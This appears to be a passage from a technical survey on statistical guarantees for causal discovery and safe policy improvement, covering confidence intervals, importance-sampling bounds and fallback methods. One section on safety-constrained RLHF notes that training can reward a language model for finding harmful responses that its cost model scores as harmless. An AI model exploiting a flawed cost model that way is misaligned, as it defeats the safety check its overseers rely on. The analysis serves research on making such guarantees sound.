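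A graph search makes many such choices. Guo and colleagues apply the idea to FCI, a relative of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden confounders. They show that if the variables are jointly normal and the correlations are Fisher-transformed, the datasets that lead to the same sequence of test results form a region with flat sides. Within that region, the estimate can fall only in a certain set of intervals, and the analyst compares it with a normal distribution truncated to those intervals.

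The resulting coverage is exact at every sample size under two conditions. The analyst must know the variance of the noise, and the treatment and the adjustment variables together must contain the outcome's Markov blanket, the set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting it. Otherwise the coverage is only approximate, with an error that depends on

ρ² = (variance of Y left after adjustment) / (variance of Y left given all other variables) − 1.

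Collecting more data does not eliminate this error, nor does estimating the noise variance from the data. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, reports that Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition generally fails. The heating example suggests why. Sunshine warms the room but does not affect the heater, so a valid adjustment can leave it out. If sunshine adds 0.5 to a noise variance of 1, then ρ² is 0.5. The analyst could add sunshine to the regression, but the Markov blanket also includes the outcome's effects. If people open a window because the room is warm, the blanket contains the window, and adjusting for the window, a consequence of the outcome, biases the estimated effect.

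Even exact coverage applies only to the quantity that the selected adjustment defines. Guo and colleagues prove coverage of the true effect only in the long run and only if the adjustment is valid, with the same error whenever ρ² is above zero.

### Keeping every graph that might be true

An interval for the true effect has to allow for graphs the algorithm did not choose. Suppose a log holds hourly averages of heating X and window opening Z, with a correlation of 0.5, and the temperature Y an hour later. In standardised units, Y = 0.2X − Z + noise, with a noise variance of 1. Open windows might make the thermostat heat more. The analyst should then adjust for window opening, and the effect of heating is 0.2. Alternatively, heating might make the room stuffy, so that people open the windows. The total effect of heating is then 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so more heating leads to a colder room. Both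 graphs fit the data equally well. With 400 observations and estimates equal to their expected values, the first graph gives an interval from 0.09 to 0.31 and the second gives one from −0.43 to −0.17.

An honest report gives both intervals. Zhao proves that, for linear models with normal noise, the union of the intervals from all candidate graphs contains the true effect with at least the stated probability at every usable sample size. This holds because the true graph is among the candidates, so the union contains its interval, and the other graphs can only add values. The intervals need no correction for the number of candidates. With ten variables and the outcome known to come last, at most 256 sets of variables could be the parents of X, so the calculation takes little computing time. However, the total length of the union can be large, and a single interval must also include any gaps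 between its parts. Zhao also proves lower bounds on the length of any valid interval. A certificate has to use the lowest value in the union, which is negative in this example. More data will not help, because it narrows both intervals without eliminating either. Structure-learning SPIBB follows a similar principle when it copies the baseline wherever rival parent sets disagree.

Chang and colleagues shorten the list by running the PC algorithm many times. In each run they add random noise to every test statistic and discard the result if the arrows contradict one another. They then compute an interval for each remaining graph and report the union of these intervals. They prove that, as the number of observations and runs grows, at least one run will probably come close enough to the true correlations to find the right graph. The union therefore covers the true effect if faithfulness holds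 and the data include every common cause.

The theorem requires far more runs than anyone can compute. In the simulations with ten variables, each run could involve up to 360 tests. With that many tests, the error formula in the proof requires more than 10^1,000 runs before the theorem's condition on the test threshold can hold. Chang and colleagues used 50 or 100 runs and still reached the right coverage with suitable tuning. A likely reason is that they set the threshold very low. At a typical setting, a run removed an arrow only if a noisy test statistic fell within about 0.04 standard errors of zero, whereas an ordinary test would use 1.96. Most runs therefore produced dense graphs that kept the important confounders. The user has to choose this setting, and Chang and colleagues offer an unproven rule of thumb for it.

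Strieder and Drton (2023), in *Confidence in causal inference under structure uncertainty in linear causal models*, consider all the graphs by inverting a test. For every possible effect size ψ, they test the hypothesis that the effect is exactly ψ under at least one graph. They discard ψ if the data contradict it under every graph, and the remaining values form the confidence region. The region contains the true effect with at least 95 percent probability, because the test for the true graph wrongly rejects that effect at most 5 percent of the time.

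Twelve variables allow more than 10^26 graphs, but Strieder and Drton need to test only those with an arrow between every pair of variables, because a sparser graph is a special case in which some arrows have strength zero. That leaves one graph for each ordering of the variables, or 479 million for twelve, and further shortcuts reduce the work. The bootstrap, which resamples the data and repeats the analysis, would be easier, but they show that it can fail badly. A small change in the data can reverse an arrow and make the estimated effect jump to zero, and the bootstrap is unreliable for estimates that jump.

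Test inversion covers the true effect, but it relies on strong assumptions. Strieder and Drton require linear relations and normal noise with the same variance for every variable. Equal variances make it possible to tell which way an arrow points, because an effect varies with its cause and also has noise of its own. But whether the variances are equal depends on the units. Converting one room's temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies its noise variance by 3.24. Equal variances may be plausible for three rooms with identical sensors, but they mean little for a heater measured in watts and a room measured in degrees. Strieder (2025), in *Structure Uncertainty in Causal Inference*, requires equal variances for only some of the variables and gives a version of the method with a closed formula. All versions still assume that the data include every relevant variable, which Strieder calls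 a strong assumption.

### Making the removal of an arrow the claim that needs evidence

Another approach tries to keep the search from wrongly removing arrows, since the significance level of the usual test does not limit these errors. Zhao cites Malinsky's proposal for a more cautious search that limits wrong removals and favours denser graphs.

Malinsky reverses the null hypothesis, so that it now states that the correlation is at least as large in absolute value as a tolerance the user chooses. The search removes an arrow only if the test rejects this hypothesis, so the level of the test now limits wrong removals.

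Take 400 observations, a true correlation of 0.1 and tests at the 5 percent level. After Fisher's transformation, the sample correlation divided by its standard error is roughly normal, with mean 2.00 and variance 1. The usual test removes the arrow if this statistic lies between −1.96 and 1.96, which happens 48 percent of the time. With a tolerance of 0.1, the reversed test removes it only if the statistic lies within 2.00 − 1.645 ≈ 0.35 of zero, which means a sample correlation of at most about 0.018 in absolute value. The probabilities of removal are:

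| True correlation | Usual test | Reversed test, tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 2% | under 0.1% |

The reversed test wrongly removes an arrow whose strength is at or above the tolerance at most 5 percent of the time, but it keeps 72 percent of the arrows that do not exist. It needs about 850 observations to remove 80 percent of these, or about 3,400 if the tolerance is 0.05. The reversed test therefore requires a much larger sample than the usual test before structure provides the saving in data that makes it attractive.

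The 5 percent limit also applies only to a single test, but a search usually tests each pair several times, holding different variables constant, and removes the arrow at the first rejection. After ten tests, the probability of a wrong removal could be as high as 50 percent unless the analyst makes each test stricter. A small correlation implies weak dependence only under assumptions such as normality, and without such assumptions no test could give a useful guarantee.

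When the order of the variables is unknown, denser graphs also make the directions of arrows harder to determine, because algorithms such as PC infer them largely from which arrows are missing. If the search keeps nearly all the arrows, it can determine few directions, and the analyst must again report two intervals with opposite signs, as in the example with the windows. In a log of transitions, the order of events in time determines most of the directions, so the reversed test is better suited to such logs.

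The reversed test produces a graph but no interval. An analyst who then computes a standard interval from the same data has used the data twice, and arrows weaker than the tolerance can still bias the result.

### What each method covers

The methods differ in what they cover and in what the user must assume. All of them assume independent observations.

| Method | What it covers | Assumptions left outside the interval |
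|---|---|---|
| Data splitting | The quantity defined by the selected graph | A valid standard interval, such as one for normal noise; for the true effect, also a valid adjustment |
| Noisy search (Gradu and colleagues) | The quantity defined by the selected graph | The same as for splitting |
| Selective inference (Guo and colleagues) | The quantity defined by the selected adjustment; the true effect only in the long run and if the adjustment is valid | Normal distribution; known noise variance and a complete Markov blanket for exact coverage |
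| Repeated search (Chang and colleagues) | The true effect, in the long run | Faithfulness, no hidden confounders; normal distribution in the main version |
| Test inversion (Strieder and Drton) | The true effect | Linearity, normal noise with equal variances, no hidden confounders |
| Union over all candidates (Zhao) | The true effect | Linearity, normal noise, no hidden confounders, true graph among the candidates |
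| Reversed test (Malinsky) | No effect; limits wrong removals of arrows above the tolerance | Normal distribution when the test uses correlations; no hidden confounders if the search uses PC |

In the smoking example of Robins and colleagues, an unrecorded cause completely hides an effect of 0.72. With 10,000 observations of the two recorded variables, a typical 95 percent interval runs from −0.02 to 0.02. The data contain no other variables to adjust for, so a union of intervals over all graphs of these two variables is also centred on zero. The method of Guo and colleagues allows for hidden causes, but it covers the true effect only if the graph search finds the right graph as the sample grows, and FCI needs faithfulness to do that. Test inversion also fails, and the data do not reveal this, because both variables have variance 1 and so appear to satisfy even the equal-variance assumption.

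## The view that learned structure may sharpen a certificate but not support it

A confidence interval that allows for many graphs still depends on assumptions those graphs all share, such as normal noise or no hidden confounders. An operator doesn't need graphs if the baseline picked its actions partly at random and logged the probabilities. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds a method on such logs and sets a strict standard for what a guarantee may assume. Under that standard, learned structure may help find a better policy or narrow an interval, but the guarantee must hold even if the structure is wrong.

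### Safe and semi-safe algorithms

The user chooses a threshold, such as the baseline's value, and an error probability δ. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy with a value below the threshold is at most δ, however the user tunes its settings. The algorithm may assume only that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process, where the program may not observe the whole state. This assumption allows for the unlogged weather and sunshine in the heating examples and doesn't specify which variables depend on which.

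An algorithm is semi-safe if its safety guarantee relies on an assumption that is false but reasonable. The main example is the assumption that the average over many episodes follows a normal distribution. This is never exactly true, but the error shrinks as episodes accumulate. The error from an arrow missing in a learned structure does not shrink. A learned structure is therefore a weaker basis for a certificate than the normal approximation, and an algorithm that relies on that approximation is already classed as semi-safe rather than safe.

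### One candidate and one test

The method puts a fifth of the logged episodes into a training set and the rest into a test set. The algorithm searches the training set for one promising policy, the candidate, and uses the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on its value. If the bound reaches the threshold, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline keeps running. The algorithm tests only one candidate because testing two could double the error probability to 2δ, and testing thousands could make a false certificate almost certain.

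Any learning method can supply the candidate, including one that relies on a graph learned from the training set. A wrong graph may lead to a bad candidate, but a bad candidate will usually fail the test. Because the candidate was chosen without using the test set, a bad one passes with probability at most δ.

With little data, the search tends to find candidates that look good by chance and then fail. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the candidate with the baseline, which limits how far each action's probability can move from the baseline's. In Mountain Car, a standard simulation of a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, the safe version of the algorithm improved on the baseline with 900 episodes, or 400 with mixing. The threshold in these experiments was an estimate of the baseline's value, and δ does not cover the error in that estimate.

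### Why reweighting needs no structure

The test has to estimate the candidate's value from episodes that the baseline produced. The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio:

w = P(episode under the candidate) / P(episode under the baseline) = product over all steps of π(a | o) / π_b(a | o),

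where π(a | o) and π_b(a | o) are the probabilities that the candidate and the baseline give to the logged action a after observation o. Importance sampling, the weighting of whole action sequences mentioned earlier, averages the returns multiplied by w, and the mean of this average is the candidate's true value. The analyst needs only the two policies' action probabilities, so an error about the environment's structure cannot enter.

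In the valve example, a learned structure produced a false certificate for a candidate policy that always starts the machine. Importance sampling rejects this candidate. The rewards are scaled so that a jam counts as 0, waiting as 0.75 and a successful start as 1. When the number of open valves is even, the operator and the candidate both start the machine, so the weight is 1. When it is odd, the operator waited, which the candidate never does, so the weight is 0. The estimate is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.875 for the baseline. On the original scale, 0.5 is −1, which is the candidate's true average.

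The estimate is exact here only because every untried start would have caused a jam, the worst possible outcome. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) explain in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that, in general, actions the baseline never takes can only lower the estimate, because their returns count as zero. The lower bound remains valid, but unlike factored SPIBB, the method can never credit the candidate for an untried action that works well.

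### The price of assuming no structure

Suppose a building warms up over ten steps each morning. The reward is 1 if it is comfortable at opening time and 0 otherwise. At each step the baseline heats with probability 0.5. The candidate saves energy by heating only in the last two steps. Each step's probability ratio is 2 if the logged action matches the candidate's and 0 if it doesn't. On average, only one episode in 1,024 matches at all ten steps, and its weight is 2^10 = 1,024.

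Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound for the mean of n independent values that lie within a range of width b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no lower than

(sample mean) − b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For the subtracted term to be 0.1 at δ = 0.05, the log must contain

n = 1,024² · ln(20) / (2 · 0.1²) ≈ 157 million episodes.

Now suppose that, in the learned structure, comfort depends only on the last two actions. The analyst can then leave the first eight ratios out of the weight, so it is at most 4. The same formula now requires about 2,400 episodes, fewer by a factor of 65,536 than with all ten ratios.

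But the walls may store heat, so that each heated step among the first eight raises the probability of comfort by 4 percentage points. In logged episodes with heating in the last two steps, an average of four of the first eight steps were also heated. If 60 percent of these episodes end in comfort, the candidate's true figure is 44 percent, because it never heats in the first eight steps, but the two-action estimate converges to 60 percent. If the baseline's value is 0.48, the candidate is worse. Yet with 2,400 episodes the lower bound would exceed 0.48 in about 75 percent of logs, and with more episodes it would do so in nearly all of them. The log provides only weak evidence of the problem, because a standard test for any one of the eight effects would miss it about half the time.

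Hoeffding's inequality also gives a looser bound than necessary, because it uses only the largest possible weight and ignores how rarely large weights occur. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* gives an example from a shortened Mountain Car problem with 100,000 episodes. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was more than a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95 percent lower bound of −5,831,000 for a value known to lie between 0 and 1. An inequality by Maurer and Pontil, which also uses the sample variance, gave −129,703.

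Thomas and colleagues then capped each weighted return at a fixed limit. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. They chose the limit using a twentieth of the data and computed a bound of 0.154 from the rest. The method is safe by their own definition. It works because most of the average comes from returns below the cap, which is not true of the warm-up example. Every matching episode there has a weight of 1,024, so lowering the cap shrinks the estimate in proportion.

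An analyst can get a tighter bound by assuming that the average is normally distributed, or by resampling the data to estimate its distribution. Either method makes the algorithm semi-safe. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, resampling gave improvements with as few as 50 episodes, and none of the methods wrongly certified a policy in more than 0.6 percent of cases, well below the permitted 5 percent. The tests used two small simulations and a model of advertising fitted to real data. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes how Adobe used these bounds for recommendations. The researchers usually weighted each reward only by the actions taken up to that point. This relies on the structural fact that later actions cannot change earlier rewards, which does not have to be learned from data. This weighting does not help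 in the warm-up example, where the only reward comes at the end.

### A learned model as a correction with mean zero

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use a learned model without trusting it. For a single decision, let R̂(a) be the model's predicted reward for action a, and let V̂ be the average of these predictions under the candidate. With ρ for the ratio π(a)/π_b(a) and r for the logged reward, the doubly robust estimate is

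V̂ + ρ · (r − R̂(a)) = ρr + [ V̂ − ρR̂(a) ].

The first term on the right is ordinary importance sampling. The mean of ρR̂(a) over the baseline's actions is

Σ π_b(a) · (π(a)/π_b(a)) · R̂(a) = Σ π(a) · R̂(a) = V̂,

so the bracket has mean zero whatever the model predicts. A good model makes the bracket cancel much of the noise in the first term, while a bad one adds noise. The analyst must fit the model to other episodes than those in the average, since otherwise R̂ and ρ are not independent.

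Jiang and Li extend this to sequences by applying the same formula at each step, starting from the last. In the warm-up example, suppose the model predicts that the candidate achieves comfort with probability c from any point along its path. An episode that matches the candidate throughout contributes c + 1,024(r − c), and every other episode contributes c. If the true probability is q, the average converges to c + (q − c) = q. If the model omits the heat in the walls and predicts 0.60, the estimate still converges to the true probability, 0.44.

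The table shows how much a model helps if the first eight actions really are irrelevant and q is 0.60. The last three columns give the number of episodes needed for a 95 percent lower bound 0.1 below the estimate.

| Estimate | Variance per episode | Hoeffding | Maurer and Pontil | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten actions weighted, no model | 614 | 157 million | 617,000 | 166,000 |
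| The same with a correct model (c = 0.60) | 246 | 157 million | 334,000 | 66,000 |
| The same with a wrong model (c = 0.90) | 338 | 157 million | 406,000 | 91,000 |
| Only the last two actions weighted | 2 | 2,400 | 2,100 | 550 |

A perfect model reduces the data needed by a factor of at most 2.5. Under Hoeffding's inequality it gives no reduction, because the range of the estimates is still 1,024. Trusting the structure reduces the data needed by a factor of about 300, even with the normal approximation. A wrong model also helps in this example, but in other cases it can increase the variance. If q were 0.20 and the model predicted 0.90, the variance would be 665, compared with 205 without a model.

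Jiang and Li proved that the gap between the second row and the fourth is unavoidable. If the analyst assumes only that actions and observations are discrete, and treats each history as a separate state, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect model. To get by with less data, the analyst has to assume more, for example that different histories lead to the same state. Jiang and Li accept needing more data because "every assumption made in evaluation decreases the credibility of the value estimate". Their method gains most when the outcome is nearly certain once the actions are known. If the actions fully determined comfort, a perfect model would eliminate the variance.

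Jiang and Li also tested a second version of their estimator, which treats the learned transition probabilities as correct and removes the noise from state changes as well. Its bias can be as large as ε · V_max · Σγ^t, where ε is the largest L1 error in the transition probabilities, V_max bounds the predicted values and the sum runs over the steps. With ten steps, no discounting and values up to 1, an ε of 0.01 allows a bias of 0.1. This version gave the best results on a record of charity appeals, using a model in which each state variable evolves independently of the others. But they had built the simulator that served as the truth on the same assumption, so the test could not show how the estimator performs when the assumption is false.

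The correction has mean zero only if the baseline sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take. Without this overlap, the model's predictions for the untried actions enter the estimate uncorrected. In the valve example, a model that predicts success for every start gives a doubly robust estimate of 1, although the candidate's true average is −1. Plain importance sampling rejected the same candidate. Before using the correction, an analyst therefore has to rule out candidates that take untried actions, and learned structure offers the most for those candidates.

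### What the structure-free bound still assumes

The logged probabilities have to be correct, and errors in them multiply over the steps. Suppose the baseline chooses the candidate's action with probability 0.51 at each of the ten steps of the warm-up, but the log records 0.50. The weights are then too large by a factor of 1.02^10, or about 1.22. A candidate with a true value of 0.44 appears to have a value of 0.54, above the baseline's 0.48. If people made the decisions, the log contains no probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate them. Simão and colleagues proved that SPIBB tolerates an estimated baseline, but their proof does not cover importance weights. The probabilities must also reflect everything the baseline reacted to. If they do not, the analyst can only assume some limit on the hidden confounding.

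The bound treats episodes as independent, but consecutive mornings in the same building are not, because they share the weather. In the extreme case where all the mornings in each block of ten have the same outcome, 2,400 episodes contain only as much information as 240 independent ones, and the margin below the estimate should be about three times as wide.

Thomas and colleagues also warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes after the update, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies every day for this reason. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) instead uses a forecast to test whether a candidate will outperform the current safe policy. This forecast needs its own assumption about how the environment changes.

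Repeated updates increase the risk. The original paper bounded the error probability over k rounds at 2δ, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05, ten rounds allow up to a 50 percent chance of at least one bad policy. The version that Thomas and colleagues recommend for repeated use also keeps old test episodes, which have already influenced later candidates, so it is strictly safe only until the first change of policy. They argue that this influence is small and that the benefit of the additional data outweighs it. According to *TAME* (2026), a study of systems that improve themselves repeatedly, testing each policy against the last accepted one lets small losses accumulate when there are several objectives.

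### Fallback guarantees

The simplest fallback is to keep the baseline for every decision, but an operator can often do better by keeping it only for some. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies one-off decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. Its algorithm finds a group of policies that perform almost equally well on the training data. When these policies would treat a patient differently, the algorithm abstains and uses the baseline. The analyst then tests the combined policy on separate data. Structure-learning SPIBB abstains in a similar way but has no separate test.

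Abstaining makes the test more powerful because patients who receive the same decision under both policies add no noise to the comparison. Suppose a trial assigns treatment at random to half of its patients, half of all outcomes are good, and the test set contains 1,000 patients. If the new policy treats everyone and the baseline treats no one, a 95 percent test requires an estimated gain of about 0.074. If the new policy treats only 20 percent, a gain of 0.033 is enough. If those 20 percent benefit by 0.3 each, the average gain across all patients is 0.06, which would usually pass only if the policy abstains on the rest.

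Sawarni and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 runs, and the error rate stayed at or below the permitted 5 percent. With 1,000 or more observations, the method also improved on the baseline more often than the 2015 algorithm did, but with fewer than 500, a simpler method did better. The method is semi-safe because its bound uses a normal approximation. *SNPL* (2025) extends the split-and-test approach to several outcomes and reverts to the baseline if any outcome's lower bound is negative.

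All these methods protect an average, and a policy can improve the average while harming many people. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that helps 60 percent of a group and harms the other 40 percent just as much. Its method limits the probability that it treats a new person who would have done better without treatment. For each person, the method tests the hypothesis that treatment would do harm, and it treats only if the p-value is at most α. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so the method relies on observable substitutes for harm. For example, a treated person with a good outcome cannot have been harmed.

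In a randomised experiment, this limit on harm holds at every sample size, even if the model that predicts outcomes is wrong. Learned structure can enter through that model, where it affects how many people the method treats but not the limit. For outcomes that are either good or bad, the limit also means that the average outcome can fall by at most α compared with treating no one. But the limit applies to an average over possible datasets as well as people, so a rule learned from one dataset may harm more than a fraction α of people. A safe policy improvement guarantee, by contrast, limits how often that happens.

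| Fallback | What it promises | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the baseline | No loss compared with the baseline | Nothing for the comparison; an unchanged environment for performance to stay as it was |
| Abstain on some inputs, then test | An average above the baseline's, with error probability close to δ in large samples | One decision per person, independent people, no hidden confounding, overlap, an unchanged population |
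| Structure-free bound by importance sampling | A value above the threshold, with error probability at most δ at every sample size | Correct logged probabilities, independent episodes, returns within known limits, an unchanged environment |
| The same with a doubly robust correction | The same, often with a narrower interval | The same, plus overlap and a model fitted to other data |
| Conformal policy learning | A probability of at most α of treating and harming a new person | A randomised experiment, two possible outcomes, independent people from an unchanged population |

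Outside randomised experiments, Jin and Egami can guarantee their limit only in the long run, and only if the analyst has a correct model of either the treatment decisions or the outcomes. So an error in learned structure can again undermine the guarantee if the treatment model is also wrong.

### Safety tests for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the split-and-test method to fine-tuning language models. People compare pairs of responses and mark which is more helpful and which is more harmful. These comparisons train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. The algorithm trains a candidate model to earn high rewards while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold. In the final test, the candidate answers held-out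 prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound exceeds the threshold, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

This test needs no importance weights, because the candidate can answer the prompts before any user sees the results. It avoids the drawback of the warm-up example but depends on the cost model being accurate. The theorem limits the average score this model assigns, not the harm people would find. If the cost model gives low scores to some kind of harmful response, more test prompts only narrow the interval around the wrong number, as with a missing arrow. Training makes this worse, because it rewards the candidate for finding responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. The held-out test does not catch the error, because it uses the same cost model.

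The threshold has another weakness because the cost model learns only from comparisons, which don't tie a score of zero to a particular level of harm. Comparisons depend on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit them equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, includes extra training terms that push harmful and harmless responses towards opposite sides of zero, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out.

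Thirty trials with δ = 0.1 produced no unsafe model, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent. Every candidate passed, so the trials never showed the test rejecting an unsafe one. The cost model also decided which models counted as safe. GPT-4, a different judge, rated the new method's responses to 100 unseen prompts less harmful than those of Safe RLHF in 46 percent of cases and more harmful in 29 percent. This is evidence that the method reduces harm, but it does not establish the level of harm that the certificate promises. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, an assumption that fails if people rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

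A safety cost can be defined without a learned model. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) let the user define violations, such as a cart leaving its track, and then count them. Their test is semi-safe because it uses importance sampling with a t-test, but it does not depend on a learned judgement of harm. For many properties of language, however, nobody can write such a rule.

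Other methods stay close to a model already running. A common way to improve answers is to generate N of them and return the highest-scoring one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) raises N above 1 only if a lower bound on the improvement is positive. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of a large sample.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how much more likely a new model can be than a safe reference model to give any particular response. This also limits the importance weights, so data from the reference model are enough to test the new one. With a limit of four times and losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,400 samples for a margin of 0.1. The warm-up example reached the same number by ignoring eight of the ten actions, but here no structural assumption can bias the result. The drawback is that behaviour can change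 less, because a response that the reference model gives once in a thousand times can become at most four times as common.

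## How much structural error a certificate can absorb

A certificate that assumes no structure needs an enormous log when a policy makes many decisions in a row, so operators have good reason to accept a learned structure that might be slightly wrong. A dependence too weak to show up in the log is also too weak to matter for the baseline's value, because the average return in the log measures that value directly. With 10,000 independent episodes and returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent lower bound only 0.012 below that average. If a missing arrow made the learned model's estimate of the baseline's value wrong by much more than that, the estimate would clearly differ from the logged average. But a certificate concerns a policy that has never run, so there are no logged returns to compare with its predicted value.

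### From wrong probabilities to wrong values

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the error in a policy's value computed from a model when each of the model's next-state distributions is within L1 distance η of the true one. Lobel and Parr (2024) derived the tightest possible bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

Two distributions at L1 distance η have a fraction 1 − η/2 of their probability in common. We can therefore imagine the model and the true environment running side by side, so that at each step they stay in the same state with probability at least 1 − η/2. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − η/2)^t. While they are together they earn the same reward, and after they separate their rewards differ by at most 1, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The error in the value is therefore at most

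Σ γ^t · (1 − (1 − η/2)^t) = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − η/2)).

The older, linear version of the lemma replaces 1 − (1 − η/2)^t with the larger quantity tη/2, which gives a bound of γη/(2(1 − γ)²). As a share of the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), the linear bound is γη/(2(1 − γ)) and the exact bound is (γη/2)/(1 − γ + γη/2). The table gives both shares for η = 0.01, along with the corresponding term from SPIBB.

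| Discount factor | Linear bound, one policy | Exact bound, one policy | SPIBB's term, two policies compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 49.5% | 33.1% | 200% |

Lobel and Parr show with a two-state example that the exact bound cannot be improved. In the model, a machine runs forever and earns 1 per step. In reality, it has a 0.005 probability of breaking down permanently at each step. The L1 error is only 0.01, but at a discount factor of 0.99 the machine is worth 67 instead of 100. If the baseline runs the machine, a log of 600 steps will almost certainly contain a breakdown. With 10 visits, the threshold in some SPIBB experiments, the log would contain no breakdown 95 percent of the time.

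Other errors are much harder to find. Suppose that in the ten-room building the learner misses one arrow for each room, and that each missing arrow shifts a room's probability of becoming warm from 0.5 to 0.5005. Together these errors can add up to an η of 0.01. A standard comparison needs about 15.7 million observations in each group to detect one of them with 80 percent power. In a building that warms up and cools down again, such small shifts probably do little lasting harm. The bound can't account for this, because it allows for the possibility that any error leads to a permanent loss.

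*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness result that further progress has to come from training models differently, since analyzing the same gap more closely would bring little improvement.

In SPIBB's term, 4εV_max/(1 − γ), ε plays the role of η. If returns lie between −V_max and V_max, the term is 2ε/(1 − γ) times the whole range. At ε = (1 − γ)/2 it equals the range, so no estimated gain can produce a certificate of improvement. This happens at ε = 0.05 for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and at ε = 0.005 for 0.99. Simão and Spaan used 0.99 in their experiments, and they would have needed about 71 million visits to each configuration in SysAdmin to bring ε down to 0.005, even with known parents.

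Doubling the exact bound to cover two policies gives 66 percent at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 200 percent for SPIBB. But the doubled bound can't simply replace SPIBB's. The simulation lemma requires accurate predictions everywhere, whereas SPIBB's proof also covers state-action pairs with unknown errors, where the new policy copies the baseline.

### Bounds that start from the graph

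A structure learner makes mistakes about which arrows belong in the graph, and these mistakes aren't measured as an L1 distance. Missing arrows are also more serious than extra ones. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), which presents a method for choosing experiments when the graph is given, notes that no choice of experiments can remove the error caused by a missing parent.

Small errors in a causal model do little harm to a single decision. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if every conditional probability in the model is within a small ε of the truth, a policy computed from the model loses at most an amount proportional to ε. Conversely, they proved that if an agent chooses nearly optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its choices, although weak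 arrows may be missing. Both results support the hope that arrows too weak to detect have little effect on decisions. However, Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a program labels images. A heating controller changes the next state with every action, so its errors can compound.

Hallak, Schnitzler and colleagues (2015), in *Off-policy Model-based Learning under Unknown Factored Dynamics*, give a bound for sequences. Their algorithm builds up each variable's parent set from the log by repeatedly adding the candidate that changes the prediction most. It stops when no candidate changes the prediction by more than a threshold, so it can miss weak parents. Part of the bound does not shrink as the log grows. This part is at least

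T² · D · m · C,

where T is the number of steps, D the number of variables, m the largest number of parents and C the influence that non-parents may still appear to have once the strong parents are in the model. With 40 steps, ten variables, two parents each and C = 0.001, it comes to 32, when the total reward cannot exceed 40. The theorem also assumes that parents are informative one at a time, which excludes the parity example.

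In practice the algorithm did far better than its bound. In Taxi and in random problems with 20 binary variables, its estimates were about as accurate as those of a method that knew the true parents, or only slightly less so. But in all these tests the baseline varied everything its actions could vary, because it chose them uniformly at random, and few operators run such a baseline.

Two other bounds depend on the graph more directly but are too loose for a certificate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) relates the error in a policy's value to the share of spurious parents in a linear model. The theorem assumes that the model includes every true parent, so it doesn't cover missing arrows. The bound also grows with the distance between the new policy and the baseline. At a discount factor of 0.9, raising one action's probability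 from 0.5 to 0.525 makes that part of the bound as large as the highest possible value.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Doing*, use a causal graph to decide which actions a policy may take. They bound the loss from a wrong graph by

R_max/(1 − γ)² · (actions on which the two graphs disagree + actions that both allow),

where R_max is the largest reward. If each graph allows at least one action, the bracket is at least 1, so the bound always exceeds the highest possible value, R_max/(1 − γ), even when the learned graph is right. The theory behind the method also assumes faithfulness, no hidden confounders and an agent that is free to experiment. In a simulated network of 50 devices, the agent's experiments raised the share of true arrows it found from 54 to about 83 percent, so roughly one arrow in six was still missing.

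*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) extends factored models to allow for error in the factorisation itself. A certificate could use this allowance only if someone knew how large the error was under the new policy.

### Errors that only the new policy reveals

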